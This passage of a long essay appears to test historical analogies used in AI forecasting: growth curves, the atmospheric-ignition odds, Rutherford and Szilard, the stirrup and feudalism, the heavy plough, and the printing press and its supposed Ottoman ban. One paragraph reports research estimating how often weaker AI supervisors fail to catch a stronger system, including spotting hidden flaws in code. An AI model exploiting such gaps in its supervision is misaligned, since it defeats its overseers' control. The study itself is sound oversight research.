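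Even without the doubtful figures, the evidence shows that growth rose enormously in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. This rise could have been the steep part of a long acceleration, or a single change from a slow economy to a fast one. Garfinkel leans towards a single change, as most economic historians do. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress, which is hard to explain if more people produce more inventions. Growth before industry also had different sources, especially new crops and newly cleared land, and nearly all its energy came from plants, animals and firewood. Garfinkel cites one explanation by the historian Robert Allen, that trade raised English wages and cheap coal then made it worthwhile to replace workers with machines.

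Replying under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a 1.5-fold error in the total for AD 1 could wipe out the evidence of acceleration before 1500. But he thought that period provided only about a third of the relevant evidence. Growth clearly sped up after 1500, where the data are better, and it was faster after the invention of farming than before. He also considered a series of separate jumps a more complicated theory, because it requires an explanation of why institutions, energy use and science all changed together.

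Garfinkel answered that growth after 1500 cannot show which theory is right, because a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration while it was going on. This seems right, because the two theories differ mainly over what happened before 1500, and McEvedy and Jones had to guess those figures. Christiano's preference for the simpler theory then matters more than the data, but Garfinkel doubts that a simple equation could describe foragers, farmers and factories alike.

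Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether b is 1, when any value above zero leads to infinity in finite time. Garfinkel conceded the point. Roodman conceded that growth may come in bursts but noted that Hanson's bursts also lead to startling forecasts, and Garfinkel agreed. Garfinkel wrote that if growth has jumped twice, a forecaster going only by the historical pattern should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. He and his critics therefore disagree much less about whether growth could speed up again than about whether the past can be used to predict when.

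### The odds of igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. In the usual version of the story, they calculated the odds at three in a million and went ahead.

The three-in-a-million figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a Sunday magazine in 1959, after interviewing Arthur Compton, who had run the atomic bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Buck, it was roughly the highest chance of vaporising the earth that Compton would accept before stopping the project, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton's memoir, published three years earlier, describes the same worry without giving odds. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told him that a bomb might ignite the air or the sea, and they agreed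 that nobody should build one without firmly concluding that it could not.

Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, did not remember any such odds. Edward Teller had raised the danger at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Bethe checked Teller's calculations, soon found unjustified assumptions in them, and concluded that ignition was extremely unlikely. When a writer repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition had been impossible, not just improbable.

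A Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller examines whether a bomb could heat air until its nitrogen nuclei fused and the reaction spread. Fusion releases energy, but the hot gas loses energy as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted more readily than they had reason to expect, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. At the narrowest margin, losses were about 1.6 times gains. This occurred at temperatures of more than a hundred billion degrees, far beyond what the bombs then under consideration could produce.

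The report contains no probability of ignition. It dates from August 1946, more than a year after the test, so it is not direct evidence of what anyone knew on the day. It is also less definite than Bethe. It calls a spreading reaction unreasonable to expect, but recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Any real chance of disaster would have had to come from a mistake by the physicists. Physicists did make a mistake later, in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

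In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI. His own estimate was above 90 percent. The *Guardian*, reporting his proposal, gave Compton's odds as one in three million, one-ninth of Buck's figure. Tegmark and three students had recently published a paper on whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. They tested this in four games, including a debate and a game in which the supervisor tried to spot a hidden flaw in computer code. They estimated that if the stronger system were rated 400 points above its supervisor, on the scale used for chess players, supervision would succeed about 52 percent of the time in one game and less than 15 percent in the other three.

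Tegmark's proposal does not depend on the truth of Buck's story about what Compton told her in 1959. A company that may be about to cause a catastrophe should estimate the risk and show its reasoning in any case. The story's accuracy matters if someone uses it to show that such a probability can be calculated, or that people in charge will stop when it is too high. The physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost because they knew most of the relevant laws. Nobody has an equation like that for losing control of an AI, and results from four games do not come close to providing one. The 1946 report suggests a more modest demand, which is that companies show a margin of safety under unfavourable assumptions and list what they have not tested.

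### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard, the physicist from the graphite story, read about the speech in a newspaper in London. While crossing a street he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons to split others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story in *Human Compatible* (2019). He says nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day, and uses this to warn against relying on experts who say superhuman AI is far away.

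The press reports leave no serious doubt that Rutherford used the word "moonshine", but they differ on the rest of the sentence. *The Times* paraphrased him as dismissing power from the transformation of "the atoms", while the *New York Herald Tribune* quoted him as saying "these atoms", which might refer only to the experiments he had been describing. In those experiments, physicists fired protons at light elements such as lithium. A direct hit released far more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used much more energy than it produced. Rutherford was therefore right if he meant only that this method was not a practical source of power.

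*The Times* reported that Rutherford made the remark while discussing the prospects 20 or 30 years ahead, which counts against that reading. He may also have been more cautious in public than in private. The historian John Jenkin points to a recollection by Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that Rutherford told him around 1930 to keep an eye on nuclear research because it might one day matter to the country's defence. With no full transcript of the speech, it is hard to say whether Rutherford was ruling out a method or the whole idea.

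Szilard's half of the story depends mainly on what he said decades later, and he wasn't consistent about when the idea came to him. He applied for patents on it in 1934, before he began his campaign to keep such work secret. But he did not know of an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and one of his early candidates, beryllium, could not. He had the idea within a day, or perhaps a few weeks, but a working reactor took nine years. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission in December 1938, and Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942.

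### Illustrations and premises

Russell's warning about experts is still sound after most of these corrections. If Rutherford meant that nobody would ever get useful power from atoms, he was wrong within a decade, and a government that had relied on him would have been unprepared. The "less than a day" figure is false, but it only illustrates this argument, which works equally well with nine years. But someone might use the same story to argue that AI could arrive with no warning. That argument depends on the speed, so replacing a day with nine years, including four years' notice after the discovery of fission, removes most of its support.

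The same test applies to the growth figures. Anyone who uses Roodman's curve to give 2047 as the likely date of a growth explosion is relying on the ancient data, so doubts about that data should reduce the forecast's weight, as in the weighting formula. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* also makes an argument from ignorance, which depends much less on historical data. Growth has increased greatly over the long run, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase. This argument gives no date, but it would hold even if every population figure before 1500 were a guess, because Garfinkel and his critics agree that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution.

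## The stirrup and the origins of feudalism

Europeans adopted the stirrup, mounted warriors came to dominate many medieval armies, and lords granted land in return for military service. In 1962, the American historian Lynn White Jr. linked these facts in a single causal account in *Medieval Technology and Social Change*. Other historians refuted that account within a decade, mainly by attacking its claims about causes, the second of the four links. Another argument in the same book has held up much better.

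### White's chain of causes

White divided the history of the horse in battle into three periods, in a passage that Tedium (2022) quotes. Warriors first drove chariots, then rode while gripping the horse with their knees, and finally rode with stirrups. He thought the last change was decisive. Without stirrups, a rider had to strike with the strength of his own arm, because a hard collision would unseat him. Stirrups allowed him to clamp a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the galloping horse, which historians call mounted shock combat.

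Hemming sets out the rest of the argument in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*. In the 730s Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in what are now parts of France and Germany, saw what stirrups made possible and began to replace foot soldiers with cavalry. Horsemen were expensive because each needed warhorses, armour and long training, so Charles granted them land in return for an oath of loyalty and military service. The grant was called a fief and its holder a vassal, who might grant land to vassals of his own. Charles's successors spread this arrangement, feudalism, across much of Europe. White concluded that few inventions had had "so catalytic an influence on history" as the stirrup.

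Much of this was already 75 years old. In 1887 the German legal historian Heinrich Brunner had argued that Charles seized church lands and granted them out to support cavalry, and that feudalism grew out of these grants. He cited Pepin, Charles's son, who began demanding horses as tribute from the Saxons in 758, as evidence that the Franks were coming to depend on horsemen. Brunner thought Charles wanted cavalry because of the Muslim invasion from Spain. His foot soldiers had defeated the invaders near Poitiers in 732 but could not follow up the victory.

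White doubted that the invasion was a grave enough threat to make a ruler reorganise his realm and antagonise the Church. He wrote that Brunner's "magnificent structure of hypotheses stands, save its keystone" (quoted in *The Stirrup Controversy*, Sloan's 1994 survey of the military literature), and proposed the stirrup as the new keystone. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016) describes the stirrup as the only remaining solution White could find. This argument by elimination depends on White having considered every plausible alternative. White also kept Brunner's assumption that a sudden military reform had taken place. If the reform was slow or never happened, there was no sudden change for the stirrup to explain.

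### Where the chain breaks

The first problem was White's dating. Very few early medieval writers mention stirrups, as KPU's *MEDIEVAL TECHNOLOGIES* points out, so White relied on archaeology and on changes in vocabulary and weapons. The Franks, for example, gave up their throwing axes and took up longer swords and a spear with projecting wings below the blade. Peter Sawyer disputed White's dating in a 1963 review he wrote with Rodney Hilton. In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach separately examined the Frankish evidence and found little support for the idea that Charles's armies had come to rely on stirrups. According to Kelly DeVries's 1992 survey, White never answered them and no other historian defended him.

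Later work suggests the change was even slower. Hemming quotes the military historian Matthew Bennett, who concluded from surviving pictures that western Europeans did not use stirrups until at least a century after White's date. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups but fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066. The Bayeux Tapestry, made about 15 years later, shows Norman riders with stirrups, but many are throwing their spears or stabbing overhand. If shock combat took more than three centuries to become common, it can't explain what Charles did in the 730s.

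The claim about riding was easier to test. In 1986 Peter Connolly published a reconstruction of a Roman cavalry saddle, whose four horns held the rider in place. Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, then tried one on her own horse. Their work showed that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the blows of riders with and without stirrups. Stirrups increased the energy that reached the target by less than 30 percent, while fifteenth-century war saddles and lance rests doubled it. If an increase of this size could remake a society, the later equipment should have caused the greater upheaval.

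Heavy cavalry also existed long before the stirrup. Armoured men were riding armoured horses into battle by the third century BC. White dismissed them as "essentially armoured bowmen", but some carried lances. Sloan cites the ancient novelist Heliodorus, who describes a lance supported by straps on the horse, so that the rider only had to guide it. A novel is weak evidence for military practice, but this one shows that people had thought of a way to solve White's problem without stirrups.

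Even if stirrups had transformed fighting, White would still have had to explain why this changed who owned the land. Sawyer wrote that "the stirrup cannot alone explain the changes that it made possible." A Byzantine military manual of about 600 already mentions stirrups, and before 700 the Muslim governor of Khurasan, in and around what is now north-eastern Iran, ordered his troops to use iron ones. Sloan points out that armies outside France kept using armoured cavalry with stirrups without becoming feudal, so something other than the stirrup must account for the difference.

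Several historians think politics determined how armies fought. Stephen Morillo argues that good infantry needs a government strong enough to recruit and drill it, whereas landowning families can raise their own sons as horsemen. Cavalry would then dominate wherever central government was weak, and he finds the same pattern in medieval Japan and China. Other historians trace feudalism to the Viking and Magyar raids of the ninth and tenth centuries, which forced each district to organise its own defence. Both explanations can account for Frankish horsemen without making the stirrup a main cause.

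Historians also disagree about what feudalism was, so it is somewhat unclear what White was trying to explain. In 1944 François-Louis Ganshof defined feudalism narrowly, as a set of obligations between lords and vassals based on fiefs. Marc Bloch had earlier used the word for a whole society, including its peasants and clergy. Some historians place the great change around the year 1000, when local lords took over royal powers, more than 250 years after Charles died. Elizabeth Brown argued in 1974 that "feudalism" was a construct that hid how much medieval arrangements varied, and that historians should stop using it. In *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), Susan Reynolds argued that the classical picture owed much to later lawyers and fitted the early medieval records badly. If Brown and Reynolds are right, White's argument would fail even if the stirrup's date fit it, because Europe had no single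 feudal system whose origin he could explain.

### An open door

White did add a caveat in his book, writing that a new device "merely opens a door" and that nobody has to go through it. Roland (2003), in *Once More into the Stirrups*, reassessed the book and its critics 40 years after it was published. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Roland thought that those who accused White of technological determinism had largely misread him and overlooked such careful wording. The engineer John Lienhard reports that Roland also thought decades of criticism had corrected White's errors and reasserted the importance of his generalisation.

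The defence is fair to White, although he also wrote in places of things happening "inevitably". But it makes his claim about feudalism much weaker. If a device only opens a door, the stirrup was at most necessary for the Frankish reforms. The Byzantines and Arabs are then not counterexamples, since they could organise their armies differently. The Roman saddle still counts against the claim, because riders who used it could deliver a heavy blow without stirrups. The weaker claim also does not explain why the Franks reorganised their society when other users of the stirrup did not, which is what White set out to explain.

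The original version is still taught. The 2021 edition of a textbook by Judith Bennett and Sandy Bardsley attributes "two direct effects" to the stirrup, a reliance on cavalry and a new class of full-time fighters, and presents vassalage as the way to support these fighters. A careful writer on AI who learned about the stirrup from a respected modern textbook could therefore be half a century behind the research.

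### The heavy plough

White's second chapter argues that a new plough helped enrich northern Europe. The older plough, the ard, scratched a groove in the soil and worked well in the light earth around the Mediterranean. The heavy plough cut the soil vertically and horizontally, and a curved board, the mouldboard, turned the cut strip over. This buried weeds and built up ridges that drained wet ground, so farmers could make better use of the fertile clay of the north. White thought the extra food led to more people and more towns. In the 1963 review, Hilton objected that population growth might instead have led farmers to adopt the plough.

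Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard (2016), in *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe*, tested the argument statistically. No records show which regions used the plough, so they used soil instead. If White was right, places with plenty of fertile clay should have grown no faster than others before the plough spread, around AD 1000, and faster afterwards. Economists call a comparison of this kind a difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the equation is

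y = β·S·A + region effect + century effect + controls + error

where y is the density of towns or people in a region in a given century, S is the share of the region's land that is fertile clay, and A is 0 before AD 1000 and 1 from then on. The region effect allows for lasting differences between places, such as mountains, and the century effect for changes that all of Europe shared. The coefficient β measures the extra growth that clay soil brought once the plough had spread.

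An earlier version, *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe* (Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard, 2013), covers 268 European regions between 500 and 1300. The number of towns per million square kilometres rose from 205 in 900 to 321 in 1300. In the model, the 1300 figure would have been 305 without the plough, so the plough accounts for about 14 percent of the increase. It accounts for about 8 percent of the increase in population density. Skovsgaard (2015), summarising a later draft, reported that the plough explained more than 15 percent of new European cities between 1000 and 1300. In Denmark, where the data were better, it explained more than 40 percent of new towns.

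The timing also fits, since clay soil made little difference in the early centuries and its advantage grew from about 900 onwards. As a check, Andersen and colleagues repeated the test with land suitable for potatoes, which did not reach Europe until centuries later, and found no effect. Their method partly answers Hilton, because population growth does not determine where clay soils are. But crowding might still have led farmers on those soils to adopt the plough. Andersen and colleagues also controlled for temperature, universities, rye growing, former Roman rule and access to the sea, though some other change that favoured clay soils at the same time could still explain part of the effect.

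The population result is the less reliable of the two. Its figures come partly from McEvedy and Jones, whose guesses also underlie the long-run growth curves. Once Andersen and colleagues accounted for similarities between neighbouring regions, only the result for towns remained statistically significant. The town figures come from historical atlases and count only new towns, not the growth of existing ones.

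An estimate of 14 percent supports the claim that the heavy plough was one cause of the growth of towns, but it doesn't establish White's stronger claim that the plough was the most important element in medieval Europe's agricultural revolution. A reader might reasonably put c, the credence in the causal link, at 0.8 for the claim about towns and at 0.05 for the claim that the stirrup was the cause of feudalism. White was equally learned about the plough and the stirrup, but historians can compare hundreds of regions with different soils to study the plough's effects, and they have nothing similar for the decisions of Charles Martel.

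### Could anyone have foreseen it?

In December 1973 White gave the presidential address to the American Historical Association. The United States had created an Office of Technology Assessment the year before to advise Congress on the likely effects of new technology. White (1974) asked in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* how well such an office would have done in the Middle Ages.

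His first example was brandy, which someone at the medical school of Salerno first distilled from wine between 1150 and 1167. Medieval writers recommended it for headaches, worms and bad breath. It later became cheap, and between 1361 and 1487 the city of Frankfurt issued five decrees to control drunkenness, with little success. White thought a twelfth-century study group would have failed to assess alcohol even with perfect foresight, because people still disagree about whether its pleasures outweigh its harm.

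Forecasters would have been wrong about cannon in a different way. When cannon appeared in Florence in 1326, the rival weapon was the trebuchet, which hurled stones using a heavy counterweight. At the siege of Montségur in 1244, one trebuchet had thrown a 40-kilogram missile every twenty minutes, day and night, for weeks. Early cannon were expensive, slow and inaccurate, and for a century any rational assessment would have favored the trebuchet. Yet armies had almost abandoned it by 1400, decades before cannon became as effective. White thought this was probably because rulers liked the noise and prestige of cannon. Whatever the reason, an office could have judged both weapons correctly and still have been wrong about which one armies would choose.

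A forecaster could have correctly predicted an effect of eyeglasses and still seen no sign of it. Someone around Lucca and Pisa invented them in the 1280s, and they allowed ageing teachers, lawyers and merchants to keep working. An intelligent observer would have predicted slower promotion for the young. But death rates seem to have risen in the early fourteenth century, even before the Black Death, and the resulting vacancies hid the effect. Anyone who judged the prediction by how fast young men were promoted would have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

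White told his audience that "history can offer no solutions", though he thought it could suggest questions that analysts tended to overlook. He also said he had chosen his cases to show different kinds of difficulty, rather than at random. They are good for that purpose, but they cannot show how often technology forecasts fail.

In the same address, however, White proposed another long causal chain. He argued that the spinning wheel made linen cheaper, which produced more rags and so cheaper paper. The scribe's wages then became the largest cost of making a book, which gave Gutenberg a reason to mechanise writing. White admitted he had no proof that paper kept getting cheaper relative to parchment after 1280, but he still called the spinning wheel the "presupposition" of Gutenberg's achievement.

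### The stirrup in writing about AI

Explicit comparisons between AI and the stirrup seem rare among AI strategists and seem to appear mostly in popular writing. The fullest is Orange Pill Wiki's *The AI Stirrup*, part of a companion site to Edo Segal's 2026 book *The Orange Pill*. It argues that the stirrup joined the existing strength of horse and rider without adding to it, and that AI likewise joins existing human judgment to productive output. It also argues that AI is replacing the team with the individual, as the stirrup replaced the infantry formation with the single mounted warrior. In its account, the warrior's need for horses and equipment produced feudalism, so the individual's need for subscriptions and platform access may produce similar dependence.

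The site calls this parallel "structural, not metaphorical", but the structure comes from White. In Hesse's terms, the argument depends on two vertical relations in the medieval column, that the stirrup led to shock combat and that shock combat led to fiefs. Historians have rejected or seriously weakened both. The comparison with subscriptions is also doubtful, because a lord gave his vassal a valuable asset in return for service, while a subscriber pays a company and can usually cancel. Orange Pill Wiki describes both the stirrup and the language interface as mechanically trivial, which is true of AI only if one ignores the chips and data centres behind the chat window. The site does concede that AI has far more uses than the stirrup and is spreading much faster.

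You On AI Field Guide's *The Stirrup Thesis*, from the same site, takes account of Roland and of White's open door. It replies that stirrups made feudal arrangements "the locally optimal solution", and that competition spreads such solutions. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued more generally that competition forces societies to adopt useful technologies. But the Byzantines and Arabs both used stirrups and fought each other for centuries, and competition did not push either into feudalism. Their history is a small piece of evidence against the idea that such a device determines the institutions around it.

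Even a reader who thinks the stirrup is a fairly good comparison for AI should change a forecast only slightly because of it. If r is 1, c is 0.05 and t, the credence that the same mechanism works for AI, is 0.5, then rct is 0.025, and the forecast should move one-fortieth of the way from p0 to p1.

Barbed wire supports the broader idea that a small device can cause a large reorganisation, whether or not the stirrup does. Joseph Glidden patented a practical form of the wire in 1874, and it gave farmers on the American plains, who had too little timber for fences, a cheap way to protect their land. In 2010 the economist Richard Hornbeck compared counties with little woodland to better-wooded ones, much as Andersen and colleagues compared soils. After the wire spread, settlement, land values and crop production rose more in the counties with little woodland.

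The barbed wire case shows that such things happen, but not how often. Researchers can check the claim about AI more directly by measuring whether companies that adopt AI replace teams with individuals, and whether those individuals come to depend on a few suppliers they cannot easily leave.

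## What the printing press changed

Few historians doubt that the printing press changed Europe, which makes it a better precedent than the stirrup. They disagree about how much the press changed, how it did so, and what other conditions were needed. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened shops in 205 European cities, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU. The price of books fell by two-thirds over the same fifty years.

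### Eisenstein's three mechanisms

The modern debate began in 1979, when the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein published *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*. She thought historians routinely called printing important without explaining what it had done. Williams (2004), in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, quotes her thesis that printing changed the character of the Italian Renaissance and was "among the causes of both the Protestant Reformation and the rise of modern science". Eisenstein saw printing as one cause among several and disliked single-factor explanations.

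Eisenstein relied mainly on three mechanisms: dissemination, standardisation and fixity. Dissemination means that more people could read more books. Scholars who had once travelled from library to library could buy books by rival authorities and compare them at home. One of her examples was the young Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who could set printed tables based on Ptolemy beside others based on Copernicus and check both against the sky. Standardisation means that readers in different cities had the same page, map or diagram, so they could discuss it by letter and report mistakes to the printer.

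Fixity means that print stopped texts from accumulating errors as they were copied. If each scribe adds 50 mistakes and corrects none, a text ten copies removed from the original contains about 500. A printer may also make 50 mistakes, but every copy of the edition has the same ones, and the next edition can correct them. Eisenstein called fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning", in a passage quoted on the website A Working Library.

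Print also preserved texts by multiplying them, because a text is harder to lose in a thousand paper copies than in one parchment copy. In 1492 the abbot Johannes Trithemius argued that monks should keep copying by hand because parchment would outlast paper, as Trettien notes in *Eisenstein 1983*. Trithemius may have been right about the materials.

The speed of the Reformation is good evidence that the printing press helped ideas spread. By the end of 1517, within about two months of Martin Luther's protest in Wittenberg, printers as far away as Basel had published his writings. *Rethinking "Distance From"* (Zhao, 2023) cites an estimate that presses produced about ten million pamphlets between 1518 and 1530.

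Eisenstein's claims about standardisation and fixity were more controversial. In a preliminary article, she called her own ideas speculations that were "certainly still shaky". A 1979 review in The New York Review of Books praised the finished book but noted that she relied almost entirely on other historians rather than on early printed books. A year later, the historian Anthony Grafton complained that she minimised how far a text could circulate in stable form before print, as Trettien records in *Grafton 1980*. If scribes were more reliable than Eisenstein assumed, printing was a smaller improvement than she claimed.

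The New York reviewer also raised China as a possible counterexample. China printed books on a large scale from the tenth century, yet modern science did not develop there. The reviewer suggested that the alphabet made the difference, since a printer of Chinese needs thousands of characters and movable type saves little work. Korea is harder to explain this way. Koreans had metal type by the fourteenth century and an alphabet by the middle of the fifteenth, but no scientific revolution. But Korean scholars mostly kept writing in Chinese characters, and the state controlled much of the printing. Eisenstein never said that printing was enough, so neither case refutes her, but both suggest that the effects of printing depended heavily on who used it and for what.

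### Who made print reliable?

Adrian Johns, a historian of science at Chicago, attacked fixity in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that early printed books were often unreliable and that readers knew it. Rival publishers pirated popular works and carelessly copied their contents, including Galileo's diagrams of the moon. Even copies of a single edition could differ, because printers corrected mistakes partway through a run and still sold the uncorrected sheets. Brahe, Eisenstein's example, set up his own press and paper mill to get books he could trust.

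In Johns's account, print became trustworthy because booksellers policed piracy, authors supervised printers, and learned societies vouched for what they published. He argued that print preserved knowledge only when "put to use in particular ways". In a later book review, Johns (2006) wrote that Eisenstein started from the premise that the press produced large numbers of substantially identical documents, while her critics treated that uniformity as an achievement that needed explaining.

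In *Printing practice done by the book*, Phipps says the quarrel between Isaac Newton and the astronomer John Flamsteed best sums up Johns's thesis. In 1712 Newton and Edmond Halley published Flamsteed's star observations against his wishes, in a version he considered corrupt. Flamsteed later got hold of about 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents. Even if the copies were almost identical, that did not settle which star positions astronomers should believe.

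The *American Historical Review* published a debate between Eisenstein and Johns in February 2002. Eisenstein accused Johns of treating the move from script to print as inconsequential. She also thought he had conflated the first printing shops with the industrial printing of four centuries later, erasing the original revolution. Johns replied that he, too, considered the beginning of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history. He said he wanted to supplement her book, but he also thought it had shortcomings that would be hard to repair from within.

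Johns is more convincing about how printed texts became reliable. If the press by itself had made them so, Brahe and Flamsteed would not have had to work so hard. But his examples don't show that print made little difference. That would require comparing bad printed books with the manuscripts that would otherwise have existed, which neither historian did. A pirated edition of Galileo may still have been more accurate than a manuscript copied from other copies, and it was certainly easier to find.

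The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass thinks both sides have been looking at the wrong product. He points out that printers print sheets of paper, and that most of those sheets never became books. In Britain's first census of production, in 1907, books made up only 14 percent of the value of printing. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, certificates the Church issued to remit sins, usually for money. In 1499 and 1500 a single printer produced 142,950 of them for the monastery of Montserrat in Catalonia.

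A printed indulgence was a form with blanks for the buyer's name and the date, which someone had to fill in by hand. Governments soon copied the idea, and England was using printed tax forms by 1515. Stallybrass concludes that printing was even more revolutionary than Eisenstein thought, and that its most radical effect was to make people write. Johns's attack on fixity barely affects this argument, because a tax form works whether or not anyone trusts printed books. The claim that printing made people write is less certain for the early period. In a woodcut of an indulgence sale that Stallybrass uses as evidence, a clerk does the writing, and most Europeans could not write for centuries afterwards.

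### Measuring the effect on cities

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) estimates how much printing contributed to economic growth. Economists had found no effect of the press on national productivity or income per head, so Dittmar compared cities instead. Cities where printers set up presses before 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities. For example, if a city without a press grew by 30 percent, a similar city with one would have grown by about 48 percent.

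The obvious objection is that printers chose cities that were about to prosper anyway. Dittmar found that the cities with early presses had not been growing faster beforehand. He also used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects where presses went but has no other connection with growth. Few people outside Mainz at first knew how to make type, and the earliest known published instructions date from 1540, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner. In simplified form, the method uses two equations:

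press = a + b·distance + controls + error

growth = m + β·(predicted press) + controls + error

The first equation uses each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press. The second tests whether cities with a higher predicted chance of having a press grew faster, and β is the estimated effect of a press. The estimates were again large.

Dittmar attributes the extra growth of cities with presses more to arithmetic than to great works of science. From the 1480s, printers produced many textbooks that taught young men to convert currencies and calculate interest and profit shares. Bookkeeping manuals followed. Books were heavy and could be ruined by damp, so people near a press had an advantage. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Much of the extra growth occurred in ports with presses, where merchants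 could make the most of the new skills. Inland cities seem to have gained much less, which also suggests that the effect of printing depended on local conditions.

In 2014 the economist Jared Rubin used the same instrument to study the Reformation. In an earlier draft, he estimated that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1530 by 52.1 percentage points, although the effect weakened later in the century. In the published version, he reports a difference of at least 29 points by 1600. The direction of the effect is consistent with Eisenstein's account, but its size depends on the date and the statistical model.

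Both studies' results depend on using distance from Mainz as an instrument, and Zhao argues that it is a poor one. Neighbouring cities are alike in many ways, so distance from almost any point tends to correlate with whatever outcome a researcher is studying. Other economists had used distance from Wittenberg to predict which places became Protestant, and when Zhao tested this by substituting other cities, the results were similar. In simulations, distance from a chosen point often appeared to matter even when an idea had spread from somewhere else, or from no centre at all.

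An invented example shows how much a flawed instrument can distort an estimate. Suppose that 40 percent of cities near Mainz had presses and 20 percent of distant ones did, and that the near cities grew by 50 percent and the distant ones by 40. Attributing the whole 10-point gap in growth to the 20-point gap in presses gives an estimated effect of 10/0.2, or 50 points per press. If 4 points of the growth gap came from something else, such as trade on the Rhine, the true effect is 6/0.2, or 30 points, and the estimate is too high by five points for each point of the gap that presses did not cause.

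Zhao's historical evidence counts more against using distance from Wittenberg than against using distance from Mainz. Luther's pamphlets crossed the empire within months because presses were already there to reprint them, whereas the craft of printing had to travel with trained workers. Even so, printing did not spread evenly outward from Mainz. German printers were working in Subiaco, near Rome, by 1465, before Augsburg or Nuremberg had a press. In a later paper, *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, Dittmar used the dates when printers died prematurely and their firms changed hands, a source of variation that does not depend on geography.

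Even a perfect instrument would not show how printing affected Europe as a whole. Cities at that time had more deaths than births, so they grew by attracting migrants. For example, if one of two towns of 10,000 people has a press and 1,000 people move there from the other, the printing town ends up 22 percent larger, but the total population has not changed. Comparing towns could also understate the effect of printing if people in towns without presses benefited from books printed elsewhere. Rubin's study is limited in the same way, because it bears on which cities became Protestant but cannot show whether the Reformation would have happened without print.

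### The sultans' ban

Opponents of strict AI regulation often tell the story that the Ottoman Empire banned the printing press. In November 2023 Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI in the United Arab Emirates, told a business conference that the Middle East had banned the press for 200 years, as Hetzner (2023) reports in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*. Al Olama attributed the ban to calligraphers who feared for their jobs, religious scholars who feared false copies of the Quran, and advisers to the sultan who wanted to see what happened to other societies first. Hetzner dates the decision to 1515 and links it to the empire's loss of its place as a centre of learning.

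Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, used a similar argument in June 2026. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he cited the resistance of the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire to print, and used the phrase "medieval obscurantist" for people who would block open AI models because they consider the models too dangerous. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he also compared American limits on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models to a ban on the printing press.

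The historian Kathryn Schwartz came across the supposed Ottoman ban on print while preparing for a graduate exam, and wondered why she had never seen the decree. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the claim through centuries of citations to André Thevet, a French friar. Blair (2023), her former teacher, describes the search. Thevet wrote in 1584 that Bayezid II had forbidden his subjects in 1483 to use printed books, on pain of death, and that his son Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Thevet gave no evidence. He had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and another man sued him for publishing an account of Brazil without crediting its real writer.

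No text of either order survives. Schwartz did find two later decrees on print, and both helped it. In 1588 Murad III ordered officials to protect two European merchants who were importing books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. That decree survives because the Medici press in Rome printed it at the back of an Arabic edition of Euclid. In 1727 Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul. Sabev (2019) describes the press as a private undertaking that the authorities supported.

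Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post he later updated to discuss Schwartz's article, objects that we don't know how many decrees from those reigns have survived, so a missing one proves little. He concludes that there was "plainly a ban in practical effect". He has some evidence. A sixteenth-century French traveller, Nicolas de Nicolay, wrote that Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal were printing in the empire in several languages but were not allowed to print in Turkish or Arabic. Ahmed's decree also excluded works on the Quran, theology and religious law.

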